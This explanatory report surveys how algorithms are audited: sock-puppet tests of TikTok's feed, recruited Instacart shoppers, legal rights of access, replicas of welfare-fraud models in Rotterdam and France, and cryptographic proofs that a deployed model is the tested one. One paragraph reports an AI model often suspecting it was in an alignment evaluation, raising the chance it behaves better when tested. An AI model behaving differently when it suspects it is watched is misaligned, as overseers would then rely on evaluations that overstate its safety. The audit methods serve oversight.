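Watching or skipping videos to check the clones would have changed their feeds, so the researchers requested the next 200 videos for each account without reporting that anyone had watched them. Four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account and far more than three untrained accounts did. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used a similar check on 25 accounts trained to appear politically left- or right-leaning. Some requests failed, leaving about 60 recommended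 videos per account from which to judge whether TikTok had inferred the intended leaning.

Kaplan and colleagues first tested the controls on cooking videos, which made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. Skipping the videos reduced their share to 16%. Marking them "Not Interested" reduced it to 4.75%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the share in an untrained account's feed. In 15 further runs across the three topics, "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

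The effect did not always last. Some accounts refused the topic over 200 videos of feed, then started watching it again. In 11 of 15 runs, accounts that had only skipped the topic then received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. The same happened in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had used "Not Interested". Some users would welcome this, since a person who watches cooking videos again may have changed their mind. It is a problem for someone trying to avoid betting, though that topic returned less often, in two runs after skipping and one after "Not Interested".

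The accounts differed from real users in that they never liked, shared or commented on a video, never followed anyone, and kept to a single interest. Kaplan and colleagues therefore do not claim that real users would see effects of the same size. They report no reply from TikTok.

Auditors can make accounts more lifelike, but this makes it harder to tell which behavior caused a result. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used language models to drive 68 accounts. On US politics, the feeds gradually drifted toward videos opposing the account's stance, whereas earlier studies had found that TikTok pushed users toward right-leaning content. The researchers suggest that political events during the audit may explain the difference. A single audit can't distinguish a change in the algorithm from a change in the videos people are posting.

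Location can also distort results. An account that claims to be in one country but connects from a data center in another may receive recommendations meant for neither. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its sock puppets on computers inside the country, set the browser's language to Kyrgyz and used each puppet only once.

Platforms also run their own experiments, which outsiders usually can't see. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review of a control group of about 10% of users. The company had withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned users to the group at random, an auditor with six accounts would have about an even chance of having none in it, and so of missing the users with the least protection.

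### Recruited users

Recruited users bring real accounts, devices and histories, which are hard to fake. They follow the auditor's instructions or use the service as they normally would, and they send in screenshots or let a browser extension record what they see. Users also make mistakes, and although the auditor can choose whom to recruit, the auditor can't randomly assign their age, income or past behavior.

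In the Instacart price test, only 193 of the 437 shoppers provided screenshots that were complete and correct enough to analyze. Others chose the wrong store or the wrong size of cereal box, or had trouble with the screenshots. The researchers guided most of the shoppers through the same 18 to 20 items on hour-long video calls. For one of the five tests, they instead gathered shoppers in a conference room about a mile from the store. The results were indistinguishable from those of the online tests, so the shoppers' locations probably don't explain the price differences.

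Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. At a Target store in Saint Paul, Minnesota, basket totals for the seven groups ranged from $81.24 to $86.78. Across the tests, basket totals varied by about 7%, and for items with more than one price, the lowest and highest prices differed by an average of 13%. Groundwork Collaborative estimates that these differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is the cost of always being in the most expensive group instead of the cheapest, which would be very unlikely if Instacart assigned the groups at random each time.

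The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart predicted the prices. None had a statistically meaningful effect, which is consistent with Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers at random. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers could easily have missed a small effect with only 193 volunteers across five stores. They also had no shopping history for the customers in the Safeway tests, which made up three of the five.

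The prices alone did not show who had set them. Instacart said that retailers control their prices on its service and that ten retail partners were running limited, randomized tests. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it scraped Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been evaluating how large that charge should be. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), Instacart had offered price tests to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers the tests had affected.

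### Legal risks and rights of access

Scraping and fake accounts often violate a platform's terms of service. TikTok's terms allowed noncommercial scraping in 2021, but by the end of 2022 they prohibited all automated data extraction. A platform can respond to a violation by closing the auditor's accounts or suing.

Auditors who recruit real users can still lose their accounts or face legal threats from the platform. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were collecting political ads through volunteers' browsers. The same year, AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram that also relied on volunteers, saying Facebook had threatened legal action.

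In the United States, auditors also feared prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized, and for years it was unclear whether violating a website's terms was enough. Christian Sandvig, who led the 2014 paper that set out the five audit designs, challenged the law in court with several colleagues. They wanted to study discrimination by creating fictitious users on employment websites. In March 2020 a federal district court ruled that this would not be a crime under the Act, even if it violated the sites' terms.

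The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit concluded in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that scraping public web pages probably doesn't violate the Act. The Justice Department also adopted a policy that year against bringing charges solely because someone had violated a website's terms.

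These changes make prosecution for an ordinary audit unlikely, but they don't protect auditors from lawsuits for breach of contract. Later in 2022, a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and through its contractors' use of fake accounts. *Van Buren* also left open whether terms of service alone can put part of a computer off limits. An auditor who bypasses technical barriers is probably in a weaker legal position than one who reads public pages. Kaplan and colleagues, for instance, had to disable a protection against intercepting the TikTok app's traffic and produce valid security signatures for the messages they sent.

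Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on the service if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and study the risks to society that the law covers. Since October 29, 2025, academic researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for nonpublic data. The regulator vets applicants and can require the platform to provide the data.

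The right covers only very large services, so it does not help someone who wants to audit a résumé tool sold to employers. It now extends beyond social media because the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

Enforcing the right has taken time. PPC Land reports that in October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's obligation to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping its public data. Article 40 does not expressly authorize fake accounts, so auditors who use them can't rely on it as a general defense.

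### The evidence behind the TikTok finding

The Commission has stronger powers than researchers, and it used them in its investigation of TikTok. On November 6, 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that the "For You" feed breached the DSA by leading users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Its preliminary view was that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk and that the company's measures to reduce it were ineffective.

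The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the finding but not the evidence for it. According to Martin, officials told journalists that investigators had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and had analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The officials also mentioned testing, but kept the methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. The public therefore doesn't know whether investigators used sock puppets, how many accounts they tested or how much of the case depends on those tests.

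One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This supports the claim that regulators can build a case without source code, but it doesn't show that they can do so from inputs and outputs alone, because the investigators also had internal documents and data. Such material matters a great deal to a charge that TikTok assessed a risk inadequately, because that charge is partly about what the company did and wrote down. For a separate preliminary finding on addictive design in February 2026, the European Commission listed its sources as TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to requests for information, scientific research and interviews with experts, but did not mention test accounts.

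TikTok's published risk report shows why documents can be useful. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the company based its rating of the remaining risk partly on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Its main measure against rabbit holes, called dispersion, is supposed to break up runs of similar videos that comply with the rules, so the removal figures can't show whether it works. An auditor using sock puppets could measure the repetition directly, but would not learn from that test that TikTok had relied on the wrong figures.

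The Commission also found that the "Not Interested" button may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to the user's request. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues only partly support this. Their accounts watched videos on the unwanted topic before marking them "Not Interested", and the topic still became much rarer. In some runs, however, the topic returned after the accounts stopped using the button, which is consistent with the officials' statement that the button stops working after a while. The experiments covered cooking, fitness and betting, and the feed may respond differently to videos about sadness.

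TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The company can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

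## Testing a copy of the system in a sandbox

Auditors have more control when they test a sandbox replica, a copy of the deployed system that runs in isolation, than when they test the live system. They can send the copy as many inputs as they like without anyone losing a job or a benefit as a result. How well the results apply to real users depends on the replica's fidelity, or how closely it matches the system those users meet.

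A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tries out a new product, often on real customers, while a regulator advises it or relaxes some rules. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up such schemes. Testing a copy of a system in a sandbox is different because it involves no customers and doesn't require a regulator.

### What the copy has to include

To build a faithful replica of a résumé tool, an auditor needs six things:

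- **Source code.** The code specifies how to combine the inputs and the weights. Without it, the auditor may have a file of numbers and no way to calculate a score.
- **Weights.** An auditor who has only the code can train new weights, but different training data would produce a different tool. Even the same data can produce slightly different weights, because training usually involves random choices.
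- **Input processing.** This turns a résumé into the numbers the model expects. If the live tool counts experience in months and the replica counts it in years, the replica will treat ten years of experience as ten months.
- **Configuration.** If the employer's cutoff is 70 and the replica's is 60, the replica will get every score right and many decisions wrong.
- **Supporting software.** The code relies on other programs, such as one that extracts text from PDF files. A newer version might read a two-column résumé in a different order and so change its score.
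- **Representative data.** With invented applicants, the auditor can compare two scores but can't say how many real applicants the tool would reject.

Unrepresentative data is the hardest of these faults to notice, because every individual score is still correct.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to predict which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were breaking the rules. Some people it flagged had to produce bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The city then paused the model. Government-backed auditors had found that residents couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results, according to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

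The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a copy of Rotterdam's welfare algorithm and published its audit with WIRED in 2023. Its article *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. It first sent the code used to train the model, a list of the inputs and their relative importance, its own evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. The journalists couldn't score anyone without the trained model file, which the city released later, when it faced possible court action.

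Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found real records from the training data, without names, phone numbers or postcodes, in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident and asked the journalists to delete them, but the journalists decided to keep them for the analysis and delete them after publication. The audit therefore depended partly on luck, as Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. American agencies regularly refuse his own requests, claiming that the material is a trade secret.

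Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains how the model works. The model has 500 decision trees and takes 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighborhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Each tree checks up to nine conditions, such as whether the person is female, to arrive at a number. During training, each new tree is fitted to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The program adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total to a risk score between 0 and 1.

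The city ranked recipients by score and investigated those at the top. The journalists counted the top 10% as high-risk. They took this cutoff from a script in the city's code that checked whether some groups were over-represented in the top 10%, though the city confirmed that it had never used the script. The cutoff included 3,000 of the 30,000 recipients, while the city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 a year. The journalists considered it a reasonable approximation because the city might not investigate the same person two years running.

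To measure the effect of an attribute, the journalists changed it for everyone in copies of the training data. For gender, they made one copy in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman. They ran the model on both, so each person received two scores that could differ only because of gender. They also compared the scores of men and women in the unaltered data.

This experiment used only inputs and outputs, so it was a black-box test of a copy, although Lighthouse Reports describes its work as taking the algorithm apart from the inside. Access to the code helped the journalists prepare valid inputs. They read the code and examined the data to find more than 130 rules that kept them from scoring people who couldn't exist. For example, someone recorded as a parent must have at least one child. The city also recorded a person's district in nine yes-or-no variables, so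 moving someone to a new district meant changing two of them.

When only gender changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group, and their average score was almost 0.02 higher. The gap in average score between the real men and women was only 0.01, so other differences between them must have partly offset the effect of gender.

Language had a larger effect. About 20 of the inputs concerned language. When the journalists changed all the inputs that measured proficiency in Dutch, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin. Another input recorded which language a person spoke, using codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, and the city didn't know what it meant. An auditor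 can therefore run an exact replica of a system and still be unable to interpret the result.

The journalists also changed several attributes at once. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother with money problems as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics. When the journalists gave everyone in the data her characteristics, 26% exceeded the high-risk threshold.

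That percentage depends heavily on the threshold, which the journalists had to calculate from the training data. About half of the people in that data had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients, so scores were higher in the training data than in the city as a whole. When the journalists kept the same model and people but used an estimate of the real threshold, the share above it rose from 26% to nearly 50%.

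The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of that size would have had about 880. Age influenced the score more than any other input, so the model's harsh scoring of young people was based on very few examples. To check their results, the journalists repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the training data. Changing a person's gender to female still raised the score, but men as a group were now slightly more likely to be flagged than women. The evidence that gender affected individual scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model flagged women more often overall.

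The journalists had no record of which people had broken the rules, so they couldn't check whether the model was wrong more often about women, or about people with poor Dutch, than about others. A group's higher scores might reflect more violations or more past investigations. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection.

Rotterdam also retrained the model every year, so the copy represented only one period. The journalists had the version from 2020 and 2021, which shared about 70% of its variables with the version from 2017 and 2018. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions, which is some evidence that the copy behaved like the original.

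### France and Denmark

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores more than 13 million households each month for the risk that it has overpaid them. Its models use logistic regression, which is much simpler than a model made of 500 decision trees. Each characteristic of a household has a weight, and the program adds the weights to get a raw score, s. It converts s to a risk score with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a raw score of 0 becomes a risk score of 0.5. The weights are in the code, so anyone who has the code can calculate a score.

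Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes an audit with the newspaper Le Monde, which obtained the code in 2023. The agency had replaced most of the variable names in its current model with labels such as "variable_1", so the journalists had the formula but didn't know what to enter into it. They instead tested the version used from 2014 to 2020, whose 33 variables had readable names.

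The journalists had no records of real households, so they constructed profiles. For each profile they fixed a few characteristics, found the lowest and highest raw scores that the other variables could produce, and averaged the risk between those limits. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, and a person who worked while receiving disability benefits averaged 0.66. This method treats every raw score between the limits as equally likely, which is a strong assumption because the journalists didn't know how often different characteristics occur together. A parent of a teenager, for instance, gets a higher score for the child but is probably over 34, which lowers the score.

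They also had to guess the cutoff, which presumably varies among the regional offices that carry out the investigations. They used 0.6, since 89% of the people flagged had scored at least that. But the agency doesn't necessarily flag most people who score above 0.6. According to *Mémoire en observations* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2026), a court filing for organizations suing the agency, it carried out 254,158 checks prompted by the score in 2021, covering about 1.9% of households. The profiles are therefore better evidence of who gets a higher score than of who gets investigated.

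The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, one of the organizations in the lawsuit, ran its own simulations on older code in which a few variables were still hidden. In *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, the group acknowledges that the simulations required many assumptions and presents the scores "for information only".

In January 2026 CNAF began using a new model and published its source code, including the weights. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the system combines two formulas, one for the months before the agency began filling in income declarations automatically and one for the months after. The second formula counts for more each month until it replaces the first in March 2027, so a replica needs the right date as well as the right code. CNAF will otherwise keep the model fixed for several years, so a copy should remain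 accurate for much longer than a copy of Rotterdam's model would have.

Outsiders can now calculate scores for households they invent, but they still don't have the real ones. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) welcomes the release but calls it insufficient. The lawsuit began over the previous model, which CNAF hadn't released when Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh filed his brief in February 2026.

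In Denmark, auditors had too little material to run a replica. GIJN's *How We Did It* recounts Amnesty International's two-year investigation of the fraud models at the country's welfare agency. The agency provided redacted documents but withheld full access to code and data, and it refused a joint audit. It said it had no demographic data on the people it scored and that it overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Without those records, even an auditor with a working copy would have struggled to compare the copy's results with what had happened to real people.

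Amnesty worked from the documents and 34 interviews. It learned that one model scored people's "foreign affiliation" and that another, which predicts whether people claiming benefits as single really are single, relied heavily on unusual living arrangements. This is good evidence that the models could disadvantage migrants, but unlike the journalists in Rotterdam, Amnesty couldn't measure by how much. The Danish authorities dispute parts of its findings.

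### What isolation gains and loses

A replica makes large tests easy to run. Rotterdam's training data covered roughly 12,700 people, so scoring everyone as a man and then as a woman took about 25,000 queries. The journalists ran tests of this kind for all 315 variables. A fixed model of this type also gives the same score whenever it receives the same input, so the auditor can attribute even a tiny difference in score to the change in input, without the repeat queries that a live website requires.

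This precision can reveal quirks that a live audit would probably miss. In the French model, a person's risk score fell if they had emailed the agency within the past two months, rose if their last email was three or four months old, and fell again at five months. Someone with a score of 0.52 could cross the 0.6 threshold by going three or four months without emailing.

But a replica takes its inputs as given, including those that come from people. Rotterdam's caseworkers were less likely to comment on the attitude of recipients with poor Dutch. For the migrant profile that the journalists tested, the missing comments raised the score slightly. A test that changed only the language variables would have held the comments fixed and missed this effect. The journalists found the connection by analyzing which variables moved together in the training data.

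People also decide what to do with the scores. CNAF says it can't fully evaluate its new model without data from real use, because staff consult a list ranked by score but also consider other information and plan efficient routes for home visits. According to minutes of the agency's ethics committee, quoted by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, staff check almost all files in the top 1%. A replica would therefore predict investigations well for the highest scores and less well further down the list. In Denmark, a replica would predict them poorly, since Copenhagen investigates only 13% of the cases that the national data unit flags, according to Lighthouse Reports.

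Testing a copy in isolation reveals less when the system responds to its users. In Sweeney's study of arrest ads, a copy of Google's system made before anyone had clicked might have shown no racial disparity. A copy of a video feed would need the videos people are posting now, and it would normally reproduce only one version of the feed. A replica with TikTok's standard settings, for example, would leave out the control group that didn't get the company's safety changes. Isolation is much less of a problem for a welfare model that scores stored records once a month.

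### Sandboxes run by the owner

An owner can also keep the copy and run the auditor's tests on it. The auditor sends inputs remotely and receives the outputs, while the code, weights and personal data stay with the owner. This could in principle have met the Danish agency's two objections to Amnesty's requests, which were that the data was too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit details of the models.

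CNAF ran its own test of this kind in 2025. Its statisticians compared the people with the top 5% of scores with all recipients in 2024, under both the old model and the new one. Unlike the journalists, they had data on the whole population. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, people receiving income support, housing aid and several family benefits were over-represented at the top under both models. CNAF has since argued in court that its study isn't reliable or significant. It also maintains that focusing on low-income households is justified, because the benefits most prone to error depend on income. The organizations suing CNAF have the study only because the agency shared it with its ethics committee, on which some of them sit.

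*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes a way for outside researchers to run such tests on social media platforms. The tests target the relevance estimator, the algorithm that predicts how likely a user is to engage with a post or an ad. Auditors who place real ads see only who receives them, which also depends on competing advertisers and on who is online. After Sweeney's study, researchers took until 2019 to show that a platform's own algorithm was partly responsible for biased ad delivery. Direct access to the estimator would have made this much easier to show.

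The proposed audit has four steps:

1. The auditor uploads an ad or post and lists of users, one for each demographic group. The users can be volunteers who have told the auditor their race or gender.
2. The platform calculates how relevant the content is to each user. It holds constant anything that depends on the moment, such as the time of day.
3. The platform counts how many users in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts and returns them.
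4. The auditor compares the groups. For a job ad, this means checking whether qualified men and qualified women received high scores equally often.

The noise is there because a relevance score can reveal something private. If a platform rates an ad for disability insurance as highly relevant to someone, that person may well be disabled. Imana and colleagues use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the results. If D₁ and D₂ are two datasets that differ by one person, M is the procedure that produces the noisy counts and S is any set of possible results, then:

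P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. With ε at 0.1, including or leaving out one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. The noise in each count would then typically be about 14 people. That is an error of 1.4 percentage points in a group of 1,000, enough to hide a small disparity, but only 0.14 points in a group of 10,000.

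The auditor can compensate for the noise added for privacy by recruiting more users. For the job-ad test, Imana and colleagues calculate that privacy multiplies the required sample by about 4 under typical conditions and by 6.34 at most. Repeated questions about the same users are a bigger problem, because each answer reveals a little more about them. If the total privacy budget, ε, is 1, ten equally precise questions get 0.1 each. The auditor therefore loses the almost unlimited queries that make a replica attractive.

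Imana and colleagues left building the system for future work because it requires a platform's cooperation. The auditor receives only noisy counts and has to trust that the platform ran its production algorithm on the right people and reported the results accurately. The researchers argue that this trust is reasonable because a dishonest platform would risk legal penalties and embarrassment. But even a well-meaning platform can make mistakes. Facebook once accidentally gave outside researchers faulty data, which undermined the studies that relied on it.

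## Checking that the tested system is the deployed one

An audit of a replica, or of an API that a company has set up for auditors, is informative only if real users use the same system. The company might supply a different copy, by mistake or to pass the audit. The real system might also behave differently when someone is testing it. Or the company may have updated the live system since making the copy.

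*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that turned up. The ads were really gone, but the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair picture of the ads people in Japan were seeing.

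### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat an emissions test, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues note in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software ran the pollution controls fully when it recognized these conditions and cut them back on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone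 couldn't explain the excess. The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen offered regulators other explanations for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory cars were genuine and ran the same software as cars on the road, so checking that they were identical would have revealed nothing. The researchers succeeded because they measured the cars in ordinary use. The nearest equivalent for an algorithm is a live test from accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts.

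An AI model may behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

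### Replaying and comparing decisions

The simplest check requires the company to log each decision, its input and the version of the system that made it. The auditor draws a random sample of entries, runs the inputs through the replica and compares the outputs with the logged decisions. If 300 sampled decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the replica would reproduce at least 99% of the log.

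However, the company wrote the log and could have altered it or left decisions out, so the auditor should compare some entries with letters or screenshots from the people who received the decisions.

Replay also fails if the system made random choices that nobody recorded. Kroll and colleagues recommend generating all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, called a seed, so that anyone who has it can repeat the run. A company that picks its own seed could try many and keep the one that gives the result it wants. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest making the seed from a number supplied by a trusted outsider, a number the company fixed in advance and something the company can't change, such as the applicant's social security number. Even then, a company that can predict the random numbers might reorder the applicants to control which number each one gets.

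Large language models are harder to replay. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that their usual arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the software and on how many requests the server handles together. One different word can change every word after it, so even the same model may not reproduce an output exactly. Some methods allow for this by comparing fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that these work when the auditor has the weights, the full text of the conversation and the seed. A customer of a closed model never has all three.

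Without a log, the auditor can send new inputs to both the replica and the live system. Suppose a company secretly diverts 5% of applications to a cheaper model, which disagrees with the main model about 10% of applicants. If each model always gives the same answer when an input is repeated, about one application in 200 will produce a mismatch. An auditor who sends 600 applications has a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch.

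If the outputs vary randomly, one mismatch means little and the auditor has to compare rates. Suppose the replica accepts 36% of applicants and the cheaper model accepts 30%. Diverting 5% of applications to the cheaper model lowers the live acceptance rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The auditor would need to send about 400,000 applications to each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A statistical match is therefore good evidence that the company hasn't replaced the whole system, but weak evidence that it never substitutes another one. A mismatch could also come from a wrong setting in the replica, so it doesn't prove deceit.

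### Cryptographic commitments

A company can tie itself to one version of a system by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. It works as follows:

1. The company runs a calculation on a file, which could contain a résumé tool's code, weights and configuration. The calculation produces a short string of characters and an opening key.
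2. The company publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date and keeps the file and the key. Nobody can work out the contents of the file from the string.
3. Later, the company gives the file and the key to an auditor, who checks them against the published string. Finding a different file and key that fit the same string is computationally infeasible.

If the company published the string in January and the auditor's copy matches it in June, that copy can't be a fairer version written after the company heard about the audit. But the match doesn't show that any applicant's score came from that version. Kroll similarly wrote in 2016 that releasing code gives no assurance that the code, rather than someone acting on a whim, made the decision.

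A company can also commit to a meaningless file or refuse to hand over the key. The auditor would then know that the company had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. A court could punish the refusal and assume the worst about the missing file.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can connect the committed file to a particular decision. It shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In the scheme Kroll and colleagues describe, the company commits separately to its decision rule, to the input in one case and to the outcome. It then proves that applying the rule to the input produces the outcome. If every case refers to the same committed rule, the public can verify, without seeing the rule, that the company applied it to everyone.

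The company could also prove that reversing an applicant's gender would not have changed their credit score. This amounts to a paired test that the company runs in private but can't fake.

For neural networks, the main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the proof has to cover billions of calculations. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and these tests ran on ordinary processors. Systems that use graphics chips, such as FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted another model to save money.

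| Proof system | Model | Text covered | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B (7 billion weights) | one full run | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion) | 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the others from Solberg. The hardware varied, so the times can't be used to rank the systems. FlashProve also benefits from a model that uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token.

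Generating a proof is still far slower than running the model. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as long with Sable, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents in rented computing. At that price an auditor could check 3,000 requests for about $190, but a company would be unlikely to prove every answer it gives.

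Committing to the weights also takes time, and the company has to repeat it for each new version. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or roughly half an hour for a model with 13 billion.

Both of the newest systems have limitations. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Solberg intends it for auditors of models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most probable next token given the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one.

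Sable and FlashProve also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its outputs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of its model differed from the 16-bit version at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The proof therefore applies to the deployed system only if the company serves users the whole-number version.

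Checking a sample of the calculation takes much less work than checking all of it. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network. FlashProve-Next, by an independent researcher named Song, spot-checks a model running with its ordinary arithmetic. At its default settings, a company could get just under half of the computation wrong on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose the default to catch common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, which affect most or all of the computation.

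Even a complete proof covers only the calculation. It doesn't show that an employer acted on the score or that the committed rule is lawful.

### Secure hardware

Some processors support remote attestation, which lets an auditor check which program they are running. The chip loads the program into a protected area, calculates its fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the tested copy. Because the program runs normally, attestation avoids the heavy computation that a proof requires and is more practical for live traffic.

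Attestation requires the auditor to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and to assume that nobody can extract secrets from the chip. Song adds that it works only on particular graphics chips, and not on some other AI processors, such as TPUs. The fingerprint also has to cover the weights and configuration, or the company could change them while keeping the same code. And a genuine attestation from one machine doesn't show that the company sends every user's request there.

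Attestation would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because a chip in the engine controller would have correctly confirmed that the same software was running in the laboratory and on the road. Commitments and proofs have the same limitation, so an auditor who uses any of these methods still needs tests that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use.

### How few answers can hide a disparity

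In an ordinary fairness audit, a company that knows which queries come from the auditor can answer them differently from everyone else's. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers it would have to change in order to pass:

altered answers ≥ (true disparity − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

Suppose the auditor asks about 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group. The true disparity in acceptance rates is 10 percentage points, and the auditor tolerates 5. Changing one answer moves one group's acceptance rate by 1/500, or 0.2 points, so the company has to change at least 25 answers, or 2.5% of the total, to bring the disparity down to 5 points. If one group had only 50 applicants, changing three of its answers could be enough.

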